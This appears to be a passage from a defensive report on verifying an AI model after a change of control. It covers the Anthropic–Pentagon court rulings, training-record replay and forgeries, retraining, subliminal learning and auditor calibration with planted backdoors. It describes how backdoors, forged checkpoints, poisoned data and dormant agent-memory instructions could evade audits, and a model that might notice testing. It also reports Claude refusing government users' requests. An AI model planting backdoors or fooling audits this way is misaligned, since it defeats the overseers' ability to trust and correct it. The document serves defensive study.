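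In an April court filing reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that it had no kill switch and could not see or control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. It added that the Pentagon could test each model before deployment.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She wrote that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access" to deployed models, and that the government had backed away from its claim to the contrary. According to the evidence she accepted, Anthropic only supplies the model, which stays the same until someone replaces it. The company can't see the Department's prompts. Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts for risk, but it can't intervene and Anthropic can't read the scores. The two remaining restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

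The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, given the company's public criticism. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the Department's behaviour. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about their draft contract and said "we are very close here". Agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

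The finding about access is strong evidence that Anthropic could not log in remotely, but weaker evidence that the model had no backdoor. "Undisputed" means that the government offered nothing to contradict Anthropic's sworn evidence, not that an expert had inspected the model. The Department and its contractors run the machines and had every reason to produce evidence of a connection to Anthropic if they had any, so the lack of such evidence suggests there was no connection. But an unchanging model can still contain a backdoor that somebody trained into it. Lin pointed to the Department's testing of each version, but such tests can miss a well-hidden backdoor. Nobody in the case produced evidence that Claude had one, and the same doubt applies to every supplier's models.

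### The appeals court's answer

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit applied a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use or deny a function.

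Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He added that the dispute over a military operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had discussed one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, noting that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

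The majority's answer to the denial of a kill switch didn't depend on hidden access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 definition depends on what a supplier does, not why.

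Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

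The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The majority in Washington saw no causal link between that speech and the government's action, saying that the Department had tolerated years of advocacy and acted only after Anthropic refused a contract term (the passage is reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Henderson did not rule on this question. The rulings are easier to reconcile on the technical facts, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

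Outside opinion is similarly divided. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a protection against foreign sabotage into a way of coercing suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), whose brief was the only outside one supporting the government, argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He did agree with Lin that an appeal to national security should not end judicial review.

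On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice the law requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the petition. The designation under the 2018 law remained in force in the meantime.

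Anthropic disclosed its restrictions and argued for them in public, so they were not retained access in the sense used here. But the majority's point about new versions doesn't depend on disclosure, because a supplier could also use a new version to add something secret.

### A frozen model or a new one

At the May hearing, Katsas said that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). He therefore thought it made little difference whether the court considered the version in use or the one the Department would soon need.

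If a receiving body keeps the version it has examined, the supplier gets no further chance to change the model, but the model falls further behind its rivals every month. Accepting a new version lets the body catch up, but the supplier has again decided how the system behaves. Accepting only some updates reduces both problems without removing either, since the body can shorten the time it spends on an older model only by relying on the supplier more often.

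A model that no longer receives updates also becomes less safe over time. Outsiders keep finding ways to manipulate it, and an outgoing controller who still has a copy can practise attacks on the exact version in use. Attackers also get newer models of their own.

Accepting an update is riskier for a model than for ordinary software. When a programmer changes a few lines of code, a reviewer can read the changes. According to Lin's order, nobody can update Claude this way, because Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one entirely. Good test results for the old model are therefore only weak evidence about the new one, so the body has to test again from the beginning.

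The risk can build up over repeated updates. Suppose the body accepts four updates a year for three years, and each has a 2% chance of containing hidden behaviour that the body's tests miss. The chance that at least one of them does is about 22%, by the same formula as for sampling boards. This figure assumes that the versions are independent, which is unrealistic because they come from the same supplier. An honest supplier might never plant anything, while a hostile one could try every time or wait for the version that the body trusts with its most important work. Replacing the whole model removes whatever the previous version contained, but a bad version with enough permissions may create an account or change other software before its replacement arrives.

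Dependence is also hard to end quickly. The Department gave its own staff up to 180 days to remove Claude after declaring it a risk. The delay shows how long a large organisation can need to replace a model its systems rely on. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the government was contradicting itself by demanding continued service from a supplier it called dangerous.

Other parts of the system can depend on the supplier less visibly. Security certificates expire, programs may check a licence with a server that the outgoing controller runs, and drivers need fixes as people find flaws in them. Testers can find these dependencies by running a disconnected copy of the whole system with its clocks set a year ahead and seeing what stops. The same test might set off date-triggered code, or a date-triggered backdoor in the model if the test includes the right kind of task.

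An organization that depends on a supplier for new versions of a model can limit what each version can do. It can have new weights delivered as files for its own staff to install, so the supplier never needs a connection to its systems. It can leave the older, better-tested version in charge of accounts and security settings while the new one does less sensitive work. It can also buy from two suppliers and move work between them, which makes it easier to refuse a suspicious update. None of these measures helps much if the organization needs the newest model for its most sensitive tasks.

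After a complete transfer, the receiving body holds the training code, the data and the machines, so it can produce the next version of the model itself, which the Pentagon, as a customer, could not. For the first year or so, however, most of the people who know how to do that may be the outgoing controller's former staff.

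## Replaying the training record and retraining in a clean room

Before those people train a new version, the receiving body can use their records to check the version it already has. *Training replay* means rerunning recorded parts of a training run to see whether they produce the recorded weights. If the records fail this check, or the body doesn't trust their contents, it can train a replacement model. How much of the outgoing controller's influence this removes depends on how much old material the replacement reuses.

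### Rerunning a piece of the training

A training run is a long series of small updates to a model's weights. For each update, the training code takes a batch of examples, calculates how to change the weights so the model predicts those examples better, and adjusts them slightly in that direction. Laboratories save checkpoints during the run, mostly so they can restart after a crash.

To replay one segment of the run, the receiving body needs the checkpoints before and after it, the data in the order the model saw them, and the training code with its settings. It also needs the *random seeds*, the numbers a program uses to generate its random choices. The body loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the recorded batches and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

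Let *W*₀ and *W*₁ be the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and let *V* be the weights that the rerun produces. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the error as:

*e* = ‖*V* − *W*₁‖ ÷ ½(‖*V* − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖)

The top line is the distance between the two end points, and the bottom line is the average distance the two runs travelled. If *e* is 0.02, the distance between the end points is 2% of the average distance travelled. The segment passes if *e* is below a chosen tolerance.

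The last checkpoint must also match the delivered model exactly. This comparison will reveal an edit made after training, like the Lazarus attack, unless the controller disguises the edit as one of the training updates. In that case, a rerun of that segment would produce weights without the edit. But an edit to seven neurons adds very little to a distance measured over billions of weights, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such small changes. The body should therefore also look for individual weights that moved much further in the record than in the rerun.

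### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. An accelerator splits long sums among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can vary with the type of chip, the number of chips and the timing. These differences build up over thousands of updates, so the same training, repeated without tampering, ends with different weights. The tolerance allows for this, but it also lets a forger make small changes without being detected.

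Later work suggests that engineers can remove most of the variation if they plan for it. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh got exact matches on three types of Nvidia chip. The trainer calculates more precisely than necessary, rounds at fixed points and records which way it rounded any number close to a rounding boundary. The auditor then rounds those numbers the same way. The largest model they tested had only 117 million parameters.

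Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab studied the same problem in finished models in 2025. They sent one prompt to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the model's operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on how many requests the server was handling. After that, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the work took about 60% longer.

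Training can be replayed exactly only if the trainer took precautions for this during the original run. If the outgoing controller didn't, the receiving body can't add them afterwards. It can still reduce the differences between the replay and the original run by using the machines that trained the model, which it now holds.

### Forged records

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, introduced the idea of checking a model by its training history, to settle disputes over who had trained it. A thief who copied the final weights would have no checkpoints from earlier in training, and faking a convincing series of them was supposed to take at least as much computation as honest training.

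Other researchers soon found forgeries that required less computation. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes how a forger can add carefully chosen noise to the training examples so that each update pushes the weights towards the stolen model. A forger can also choose a starting point close to the stolen model and present it as random.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes training records that pass the check even though they contain at least one update that honest training could not have produced. The original scheme saves computation by rerunning only the largest updates, so a forger who knows this can make the false update a small one.

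An outgoing controller can forge a training record more easily than a thief can, because it has the true record, can afford to spend more than the original run cost, and needs to falsify only the part that would reveal the backdoor. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, under which a forgery should be infeasible however much computing the forger can realistically buy. They don't prove that their tests meet this standard, and they describe the tests as an opening proposal.

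Their main protection against invented histories is to make the random seed depend on the data. If *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the training examples, and *r* is a random number chosen by the trainer, then:

seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ‖ *H*(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*d*ₙ) ‖ *r*)

The seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example would give a completely different seed and order, so a forger can't adjust the data to suit a particular step. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) similarly suggests that the trainer commit to its data and settings before training starts, when nobody yet knows the final weights.

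Neither protection can be added after training. A laboratory that never expected to give up its model probably chose its seeds some other way and lodged no commitments. Its record could still pass every replay, but the receiving body would have less reason to believe that no other training history could have produced the same weights. A laboratory that thinks a transfer is possible could start now to lodge hashes of its data and checkpoints with an outside party as it trains.

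### Replay on a budget

Rerunning the whole training run would cost as much as the original. Suppose the run cost $500 million and had 1,000 segments, one of which the controller falsified. Rerunning 50 segments chosen at random would cost about $25 million and have only a 5% chance of finding the false one. The body therefore needs a cheap way to identify suspicious segments.

Choi and colleagues found one in the way models memorise. A model predicts an example unusually well just after training on it, then gradually loses this advantage. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define:

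*M*(*d*, *W*) = the model's average error on examples it never saw − its error on *d*

If the record is true, *M* should jump at the checkpoint that follows *d*. The test only needs to run the model, not train it, and it works on a small sample. With 1% of the data, the new tests add about 1.3% to the cost of the original training, or $6.5 million for the $500 million run, not including the cost of rerunning whatever they flag.

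The team trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They then forged the training record in several ways.

| Forgery | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data after it |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | The invented checkpoints had not memorised the data that supposedly produced them |
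| Claiming data that the model never saw | Too few of the claimed examples showed the jump in memorisation |
| Training on extra data and not reporting it | An unusually large change in the weights, which a rerun then failed to reproduce |

The memorisation test can't find unreported data, because the tester doesn't know which examples to try. The smallest secret addition in the experiment was code equal to 5% of one segment, or roughly 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments totalled about a sixtieth of that. Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions spread over few segments and can't yet detect planted backdoors.

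Error rates are also uncertain. The team repeated the test for extra data with four random seeds, too few to estimate how often an honest segment would fail. If 1% of honest segments failed, a record with 1,000 of them would produce about ten false alarms. The memorisation signal grew clearer as models got larger, up to 1 billion parameters, the largest size tested. But it seemed weaker near the end of training, when a controller would be most likely to add a backdoor.

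Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap. The model generates its own examples as it trains, so nobody can fix the data in advance, and Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning. A receiving body could record the model's attempts and scores and replay the updates that followed. It would also have to check that the attempts came from the model as it was at that point in training, and that the scores came from the grader.

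### What a perfect replay would establish

Even an exact replay of every segment would show only that the record produced the weights. If the controller poisoned the data and left the poisoned data in the record, the replay would succeed and reproduce the backdoor. Wheeler's compiler check has the same limit.

Replaying the training record can reveal that the controller removed poisoned examples before the handover. This gives the receiving body some assurance that it is searching the right data, though the body still has to recognise the poisoned examples among trillions of tokens.

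### Four depths of retraining

If the receiving body decides that it can't trust the delivered weights, whatever the record shows, it can retrain to one of four depths. It can fine-tune the finished model further, which means a short extra round of training. It can go back to the delivered base model and repeat the later training, or repeat all the training from random weights with the delivered data and code. The deepest option is *clean-room retraining*, which means training a model with data, code, machines and staff that the outgoing controller had no way to influence.

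Published training costs vary widely. DeepSeek reported that the final run of its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at rental prices. Only 5,000 of those hours, worth about $10,000, went to the later training. DeepSeek also reported that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 cost $294,000. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million. xAI said Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much computing as its pretraining, so repeating the later training of a similar model could cost nearly $250 million.

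Epoch has found that the cost of the largest runs grows by a factor of two to three each year. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, a leading model in December 2026 would cost between $1.3 billion and $2.3 billion to train. This extrapolation covers one successful run and excludes the research that led to it.

| Retraining | What it removes | What can survive | Computing cost |
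|---|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning | Little that anyone hid carefully | Most backdoors, from any stage | Thousands of dollars to a few million |
| Repeating the later training | Backdoors from the old later training, and edits to the finished weights | Poison from pretraining, edits to the base model, and poison in any later data the body reuses | $10,000 for DeepSeek-V3; nearly $250 million for Grok 4 |
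| Repeating all the training | Edits to any weights, and the effects of anything missing from the delivered record | Poison in the delivered data; malicious training code | $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3; $490 million for Grok 4; perhaps $1.3–2.3 billion for a leading model in late 2026 |
| Clean-room retraining | Everything that depends on the outgoing controller's material | Poison on the public web; anything the new suppliers or staff add | The same, plus data, research and failed runs |

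More fine-tuning is the weakest option because training without the trigger tends to leave a backdoor in place, as *Sleeper Agents* showed. Repeating the later training can bring out a backdoor planted in pretraining, as it did in Hu and colleagues' agents, even though it looks much more thorough than fine-tuning and is cheap for some models.

If the body repeats all the training, it can filter the data and rebuild the training code first, then compare the new model with the delivered one. If the record is accurate, the two should behave much alike. If the delivered model has a behavior that the new one lacks, the cause may be something the controller left out of the record. Even untampered runs differ by chance, so a difference is a reason to investigate but does not prove that anything was left out.

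Finding the time to retrain may be harder than finding the money. Epoch estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each of the 20,000 accelerators in the hypothetical transfer sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a good rate for Nvidia's H100, a training run of that size would take about two years. Newer chips would shorten this, but the body would also want some of them to run the model it already has.

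### What a clean room would take

The term "clean room" comes from the computer industry. In the 1980s, firms that wanted to make machines compatible with IBM's had one team study IBM's start-up program and write a description of what it did. A second team, which had never seen the program, wrote a new one from the description. Similarly, a receiving body could have the outgoing controller's engineers explain in writing how they trained the model, have reviewers examine the explanation, and have other people write the code. The reviewers would need to know enough to notice bad advice, such as a recommended setting that weakens a safety check.

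Those other people would have to repeat much of the laboratory's research. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final runs of released models. A new team could skip many of the dead ends if it had honest advice, but it would still make mistakes. Its first model would probably be well behind the one it was meant to replace.

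Independent data are also hard to get. A controller that expects to lose its laboratory could put poisoned pages on the public web for its successor to collect. The body could use only archived copies of the web made before the transfer seemed likely, but its model would then know less about recent events.

### Help from the old model

Laboratories now use existing models at almost every stage of building the next one, so a receiving body that retrains from scratch could easily reintroduce the old model's influence.

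The old model might write training examples, and a loyal one could put its preferences into them. It might grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Even a slight preference for answers that suit its principal could shape the new model over millions of comparisons, although the grader would write none of the training text. The old model might also choose which documents to keep, and drop those that criticise its maker. If it writes the training code, the risks described earlier apply.

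Reviewers can look for bias in examples and grades, but this might not be enough. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They filter out any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal.

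In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Harmful tendencies could pass the same way. Traits generally didn't pass when the teacher and student came from different base models. The team also proved that if both start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

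If the receiving body repeats only the later training, starting from the delivered base model and using examples written by the delivered assistant, the teacher and student share a base, which is the condition under which traits passed from teacher to student. A clean-room model would not share a base with the assistant. When repeating all the training, the body should also choose a new random seed so that the model starts from different weights, although replaying the record requires the old seed.

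### How strong the effect is

Nief and colleagues found the effect much more fragile than it first appeared. They used LoRA, a common method that trains a small adapter instead of the model's own weights. The adapter's *rank* sets how much it can learn. Traits passed best at an intermediate rank that differed by trait. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never passed. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights, and they also found no effect in Llama 3.1.

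The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. The researchers trained it on numbers from a wolf-loving model, using its usual system prompt and a rank-32 adapter. It then named the wolf 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt. In another version, they trained it with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, using a rank-8 adapter. It then named the wolf 97.9% of the time with that prompt and 0.9% with its usual one.

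That last result looks a lot like a backdoor triggered by the system prompt. Someone who tested the model only under its usual prompt would have concluded that it disliked wolves. A receiving body that trains with the laboratory's old system prompt, then tests with a new one, could make the same mistake.

The result for full training is more reassuring, because a body that repeats the later training would normally train all the weights. But these were small models trained on 10,000 examples each, and most of the traits were favourite animals. Cloud and colleagues got some of their strongest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a related attack that did pass between different models, including to GPT-4.1. It worked even after another model had paraphrased every example, and it could plant behaviour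 that a password activates.

Subliminal learning is another reason to have an unrelated supplier's model, built on a different base model, write or grade any examples. This brings in that supplier's influence instead, but it would do the same harm only if the supplier wanted the same thing as the outgoing controller. Filtering the old model's examples is much weaker protection, since the lists of numbers transmitted traits even after strict filtering.

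### TikTok's promise to retrain

The best-known promise to retrain a system after a change of control concerns TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos users see. In 2024, the US Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up TikTok's US operations or face a ban. The law also required an end to any cooperation with ByteDance on running the algorithm. An executive order from the White House (2025) approved a plan for "trusted security partners" to retrain and monitor every recommendation model that uses American users' data.

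A new joint venture took over in January 2026. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture would "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US user data and continually review the source code with help from Oracle, which hosts the system. Silver Lake, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%.

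ByteDance also kept the rights to the algorithm. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis, the venture licenses a copy from ByteDance. Quartz (2026) notes that the venture retrains and reviews the algorithm only after ByteDance hands it over. Gordon (2026) writes in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the arrangement looked a lot like one ByteDance had proposed years before.

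In May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to the venture with the questions that a receiving body would ask. He asked whether it would retrain the whole core recommendation system or only parts of it, on which data and by when. He also asked whether ByteDance had transferred code once or would keep supplying updates, and who would design and train each model. In a separate letter, Markey (2026) asked Oracle whether it would do the retraining, audit it, or neither. The executive order had assigned the retraining to the security partners, while the January announcement assigned it to the venture and mentioned Oracle's help only with source code. Oracle had refused requests from Markey's staff for a briefing.

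Markey was equally doubtful about the code review. In 2024, a Justice Department official had put TikTok's source code at two billion lines and cited Oracle's estimate that reviewing it would take three years, or about 1.8 million lines a day. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that earlier audits stalled because there was so much code. AI systems could now read it far faster, but the official also objected that a reviewer couldn't tell whether someone would use a feature for commercial or malicious purposes. Markey added the case of an urgent security patch from ByteDance with something hidden in it. The venture would have to release the patch unread or leave its users exposed.

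Markey asked for answers by 18 June, but neither company appears to have published any. The fullest later account is a Justice Department opinion from July, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). It concludes that federal employees may use the new TikTok on official devices, partly because the venture "is" retraining the algorithm and ByteDance therefore no longer counts as its developer. The evidence for the retraining is a letter of 6 March from the venture's own general counsel, written before Markey asked his questions. In August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) lifted the government-wide ban based on that opinion.

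The public documents don't show which depth of retraining this is. If the venture started from ByteDance's trained weights, the retraining is closest to more fine-tuning. If it started from random weights, the retraining is closer to repeating all the training with the received code, although on a different selection of data. Neither can be a clean room, because the code comes from ByteDance under a continuing licence.

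"Retraining" may also mean less for a recommendation system than for a language model. In 2022, ByteDance's engineers described Monolith, a system that updates a recommendation model from users' clicks within minutes. An algorithm like that retrains on user data all the time, whoever owns it. The data also carry the old system's influence, since Americans could only click on videos that the old algorithm showed them.

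Outsiders can check who owns the venture and who sits on its board. They can also use test accounts to compare what the app recommends over time, but a change might come from new users, videos or moderation rules as easily as from retraining. Outside experts audit the venture's privacy and security programme, but neither the January announcement nor the July opinion mentions an independent check of the retraining. Like replay, such a check would need the starting weights, data, code and checkpoints, and the venture has published none of them.

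## Combining the checks into a decision to accept

Unlike the outsiders examining TikTok, a receiving body would hold the weights, data, code and checkpoints. It would still have to decide what to check first, how much to trust a clean result and when to start using the system.

### Working from the bottom up

Harack and colleagues advise verifying a digital system "from the ground up", because a result from one layer is only as reliable as the layers beneath it. For the hypothetical transfer, this suggests doing the checks in the following order.

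| Step | What the body does | Why it comes before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the system | Cuts outside connections, controls the doors, and copies logs and firmware as evidence | Replacing the keys takes weeks, and someone with an old key could use that time to open new accounts or destroy records |
| 2. Replace identities and keys | Builds a new identity system on a few newly bought machines | Someone with an administrator account could put an implant back on a machine that engineers had just cleaned |
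| 3. Establish trusted machines | Replaces servers in critical positions and rewrites firmware on the rest | A compromised machine can alter a program while compiling it |
| 4. Rebuild the code | Compiles reviewed source and discards the delivered programs | Every test or replay of the model runs through this code |
| 5. Test, replay or replace the model | Examines the weights, or trains new ones | |

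The steps can overlap. For example, the body can order replacement servers on the first day and start reading source code on its own laptops.

Suppose the body instead starts with the model, and replays part of its training on the delivered machines with the delivered code to check that the resulting weights match the recorded checkpoint. Altered code could skip the training, load that checkpoint, add a little noise to imitate rounding differences, and report a match. Rebuilding the code wouldn't help if the machine that compiled it had altered firmware, and cleaning that machine wouldn't help if a former administrator could still log in and alter it again.

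Testing too early matters less if auditors find a backdoor, because they can confirm it later on a clean machine. But finding nothing in the first week is almost no evidence that there is no backdoor. The body should also record which machine and build produced each result, so that if engineers later find an implant in one server, they know which tests to repeat.

Rebuilding the code isn't quite enough for step 4 if the model works as an agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical company whose agents share a stored memory containing a dormant instruction to delete every file and backup they can reach. Replacing the model would leave the instruction in place, and restoring an old backup could bring it back after someone had removed it. The body should therefore start its agents with empty memories and keep the old backups only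 as evidence.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose the body thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a backdoor. The model passes a test that catches 40% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm.

Imagine 1,000 such transfers. About 100 of the models have a backdoor, and the test catches 40 of them. The other 60 pass, along with all 900 clean models. Of the 960 models that pass, 60 have a backdoor, which is 6.25%. If *s* is the suspicion before the test and *c* is the test's catch rate, then:

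suspicion after a clean result = *s*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *sc*)

If the test catches 17% of backdoors, suspicion falls only to 8.4%. It would have to catch about 91% to bring suspicion down to 1%.

Both catch rates resemble figures in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, but the paper's figures are shares of audits and replies, and its auditors already knew whom the model served. Neither figure measures the share of backdoored models that an audit would catch.

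False alarms make both clean results and alarms weaker evidence. If the 40% test also flagged 10% of clean models, a clean result would lower suspicion to 6.9%, and an alarm would raise it only to 31%. The body would need a second, different test before it accused anyone.

Combining tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Harack and colleagues give the example of two checks that a cheat could evade 20% and 5% of the time. If the checks are independent, the cheat evades both only 1% of the time. Passing five independent tests that each catch 40% of backdoors would similarly reduce a 10% suspicion of a backdoor to just under 1%. But five tests that all looked for a suspicious string of text would miss a backdoor triggered by the date, and passing the other four would add almost nothing to passing the first.

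The initial 10% is also a guess, since there is no record of past transfers to estimate it from. If the system passed the 40% test, someone who started at 1% would end at 0.6%, and someone who started at 50% would end at 37.5%. Two officials who disagreed before the test would still disagree after it. They can at least agree on how good the test is, because they can measure that.

### Measuring the auditors with planted backdoors

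*Calibrating alignment evals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a 97% pass rate means very different things depending on whether the test catches 60% or 99% of faults. It recommends borrowing *mutation testing* from software engineering, where programmers deliberately put faults into a program and count how many their tests find.

A receiving body could do this with the practice exercise described earlier. One team plants backdoors in 20 copies of the delivered model and mixes them with copies it has left unaltered. The auditors don't know how many of each there are. If they catch eight of the 20, their measured catch rate is 40%, but with so few copies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. If they then find no backdoor in the delivered model, a 10% suspicion that it has one would fall to between 4% and 8%.

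A single average detection rate can also mislead. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors' success depended heavily on how the hidden behaviour had been trained, so the body needs a separate rate for each kind of backdoor it fears. It can also test the auditors on copies that show a loyalty more or less often, such as in 5% or 50% of relevant conversations, to learn roughly how weak a loyalty they can detect.

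The clean and backdoored copies must also be hard to distinguish by anything other than the backdoor. In the blind test by Treutlein and colleagues, even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's production model did. The automated auditor would have identified all three saboteurs without human help if it had compared them with the production model instead. A team that gives its clean copies less extra training than its backdoored ones could likewise make the backdoored copies easier to spot, and so overestimate its catch rate.

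After a transfer, the "clean" copies come from a model that may already have a backdoor. If auditors flag one of these copies, they may have raised a false alarm or found a real backdoor, so the organisers should investigate before counting it as an error.

The same method works for data filters. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples that a filter should catch, because a filter that lets them through may have been sabotaged.

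The measured catch rate is best treated as a rough upper limit, because the outgoing controller could check its backdoor against the published tests before the handover. *Calibrating alignment evals* proposes a harder exercise, in which the people planting the backdoor train a model to pass the evaluation. If the catch rate then fell from 40% to 10%, a clean result would lower the estimated probability of a backdoor only from 10% to 9.1%.

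Mutation testing works on ordinary software partly because a program can't notice that someone is testing it, but a capable model might notice. Fine-tuning 20 copies of a frontier model is also expensive, although a body that holds the laboratory's machines could do it more easily than most auditors.

### How arms inspectors check their instruments

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with measuring equipment. To verify that a sealed container holds a warhead, they may need to use a detector inside the other country's facility, and that country will want to handle the detector first. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) describes about 30 years of research on how both sides could come to trust such a device.

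MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, separate the two sides' concerns. The *host* owns the warhead and wants to be sure that the detector won't reveal its design. Checking this is *certification*. The *monitoring party* wants to be sure that the detector reports the truth, and checking that is *authentication*. (Usage varies. According to PNNL, a US government laboratory, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses "authentication" for checking data and "vulnerability assessment" for checking equipment.) Each side would like to be the last to inspect the device, which is impossible if there is only one. MacArthur and colleagues propose making several:

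1. Both sides design the detector together.
2. The host certifies several identical units.
3. The monitoring party picks one unit at random to use and at least one more to take home.
4. At home, it takes the second unit apart and compares it with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the first unit inside the host's facility.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host can't know which unit the monitors will use and which they will take home to dismantle. Suppose it makes ten units and tampers with five. It succeeds undetected only if the monitors use a tampered unit and take home a clean one, which has a probability of 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. Tampering with more or fewer units would lower its chance. If the monitors took three units home, the host's best chance would be about 13%. These figures assume that the home inspection always finds tampering and that nobody can access the chosen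 units before they are used or inspected.

A receiving body could assign some of its hardware at random, for instance by drawing lots to decide which servers will hold keys and which a laboratory will dismantle. But Harack and colleagues say there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so the method fails if a single altered chip is enough to do serious harm.

Choosing copies at random doesn't help with software or weights, because every copy of a file is identical and a backdoor in one is in all of them. The body can examine as many copies as it likes without using any up, but it has no agreed design to compare them with, though it can compare a program with its source code. MacArthur and colleagues would also bar either side from adding a "black box", meaning any part that the other doesn't fully understand, but no frontier model could meet that rule.

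The scheme also depends on cooperation. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both sides want the agreement to work, and they expect a host to behave partly because it will be the monitoring party on the next visit. A laboratory that has lost its model to a government may have neither reason to cooperate. If the laboratory negotiates the transfer, the two sides could still do something like joint design by agreeing a year ahead on how the laboratory will record its training and build its software.

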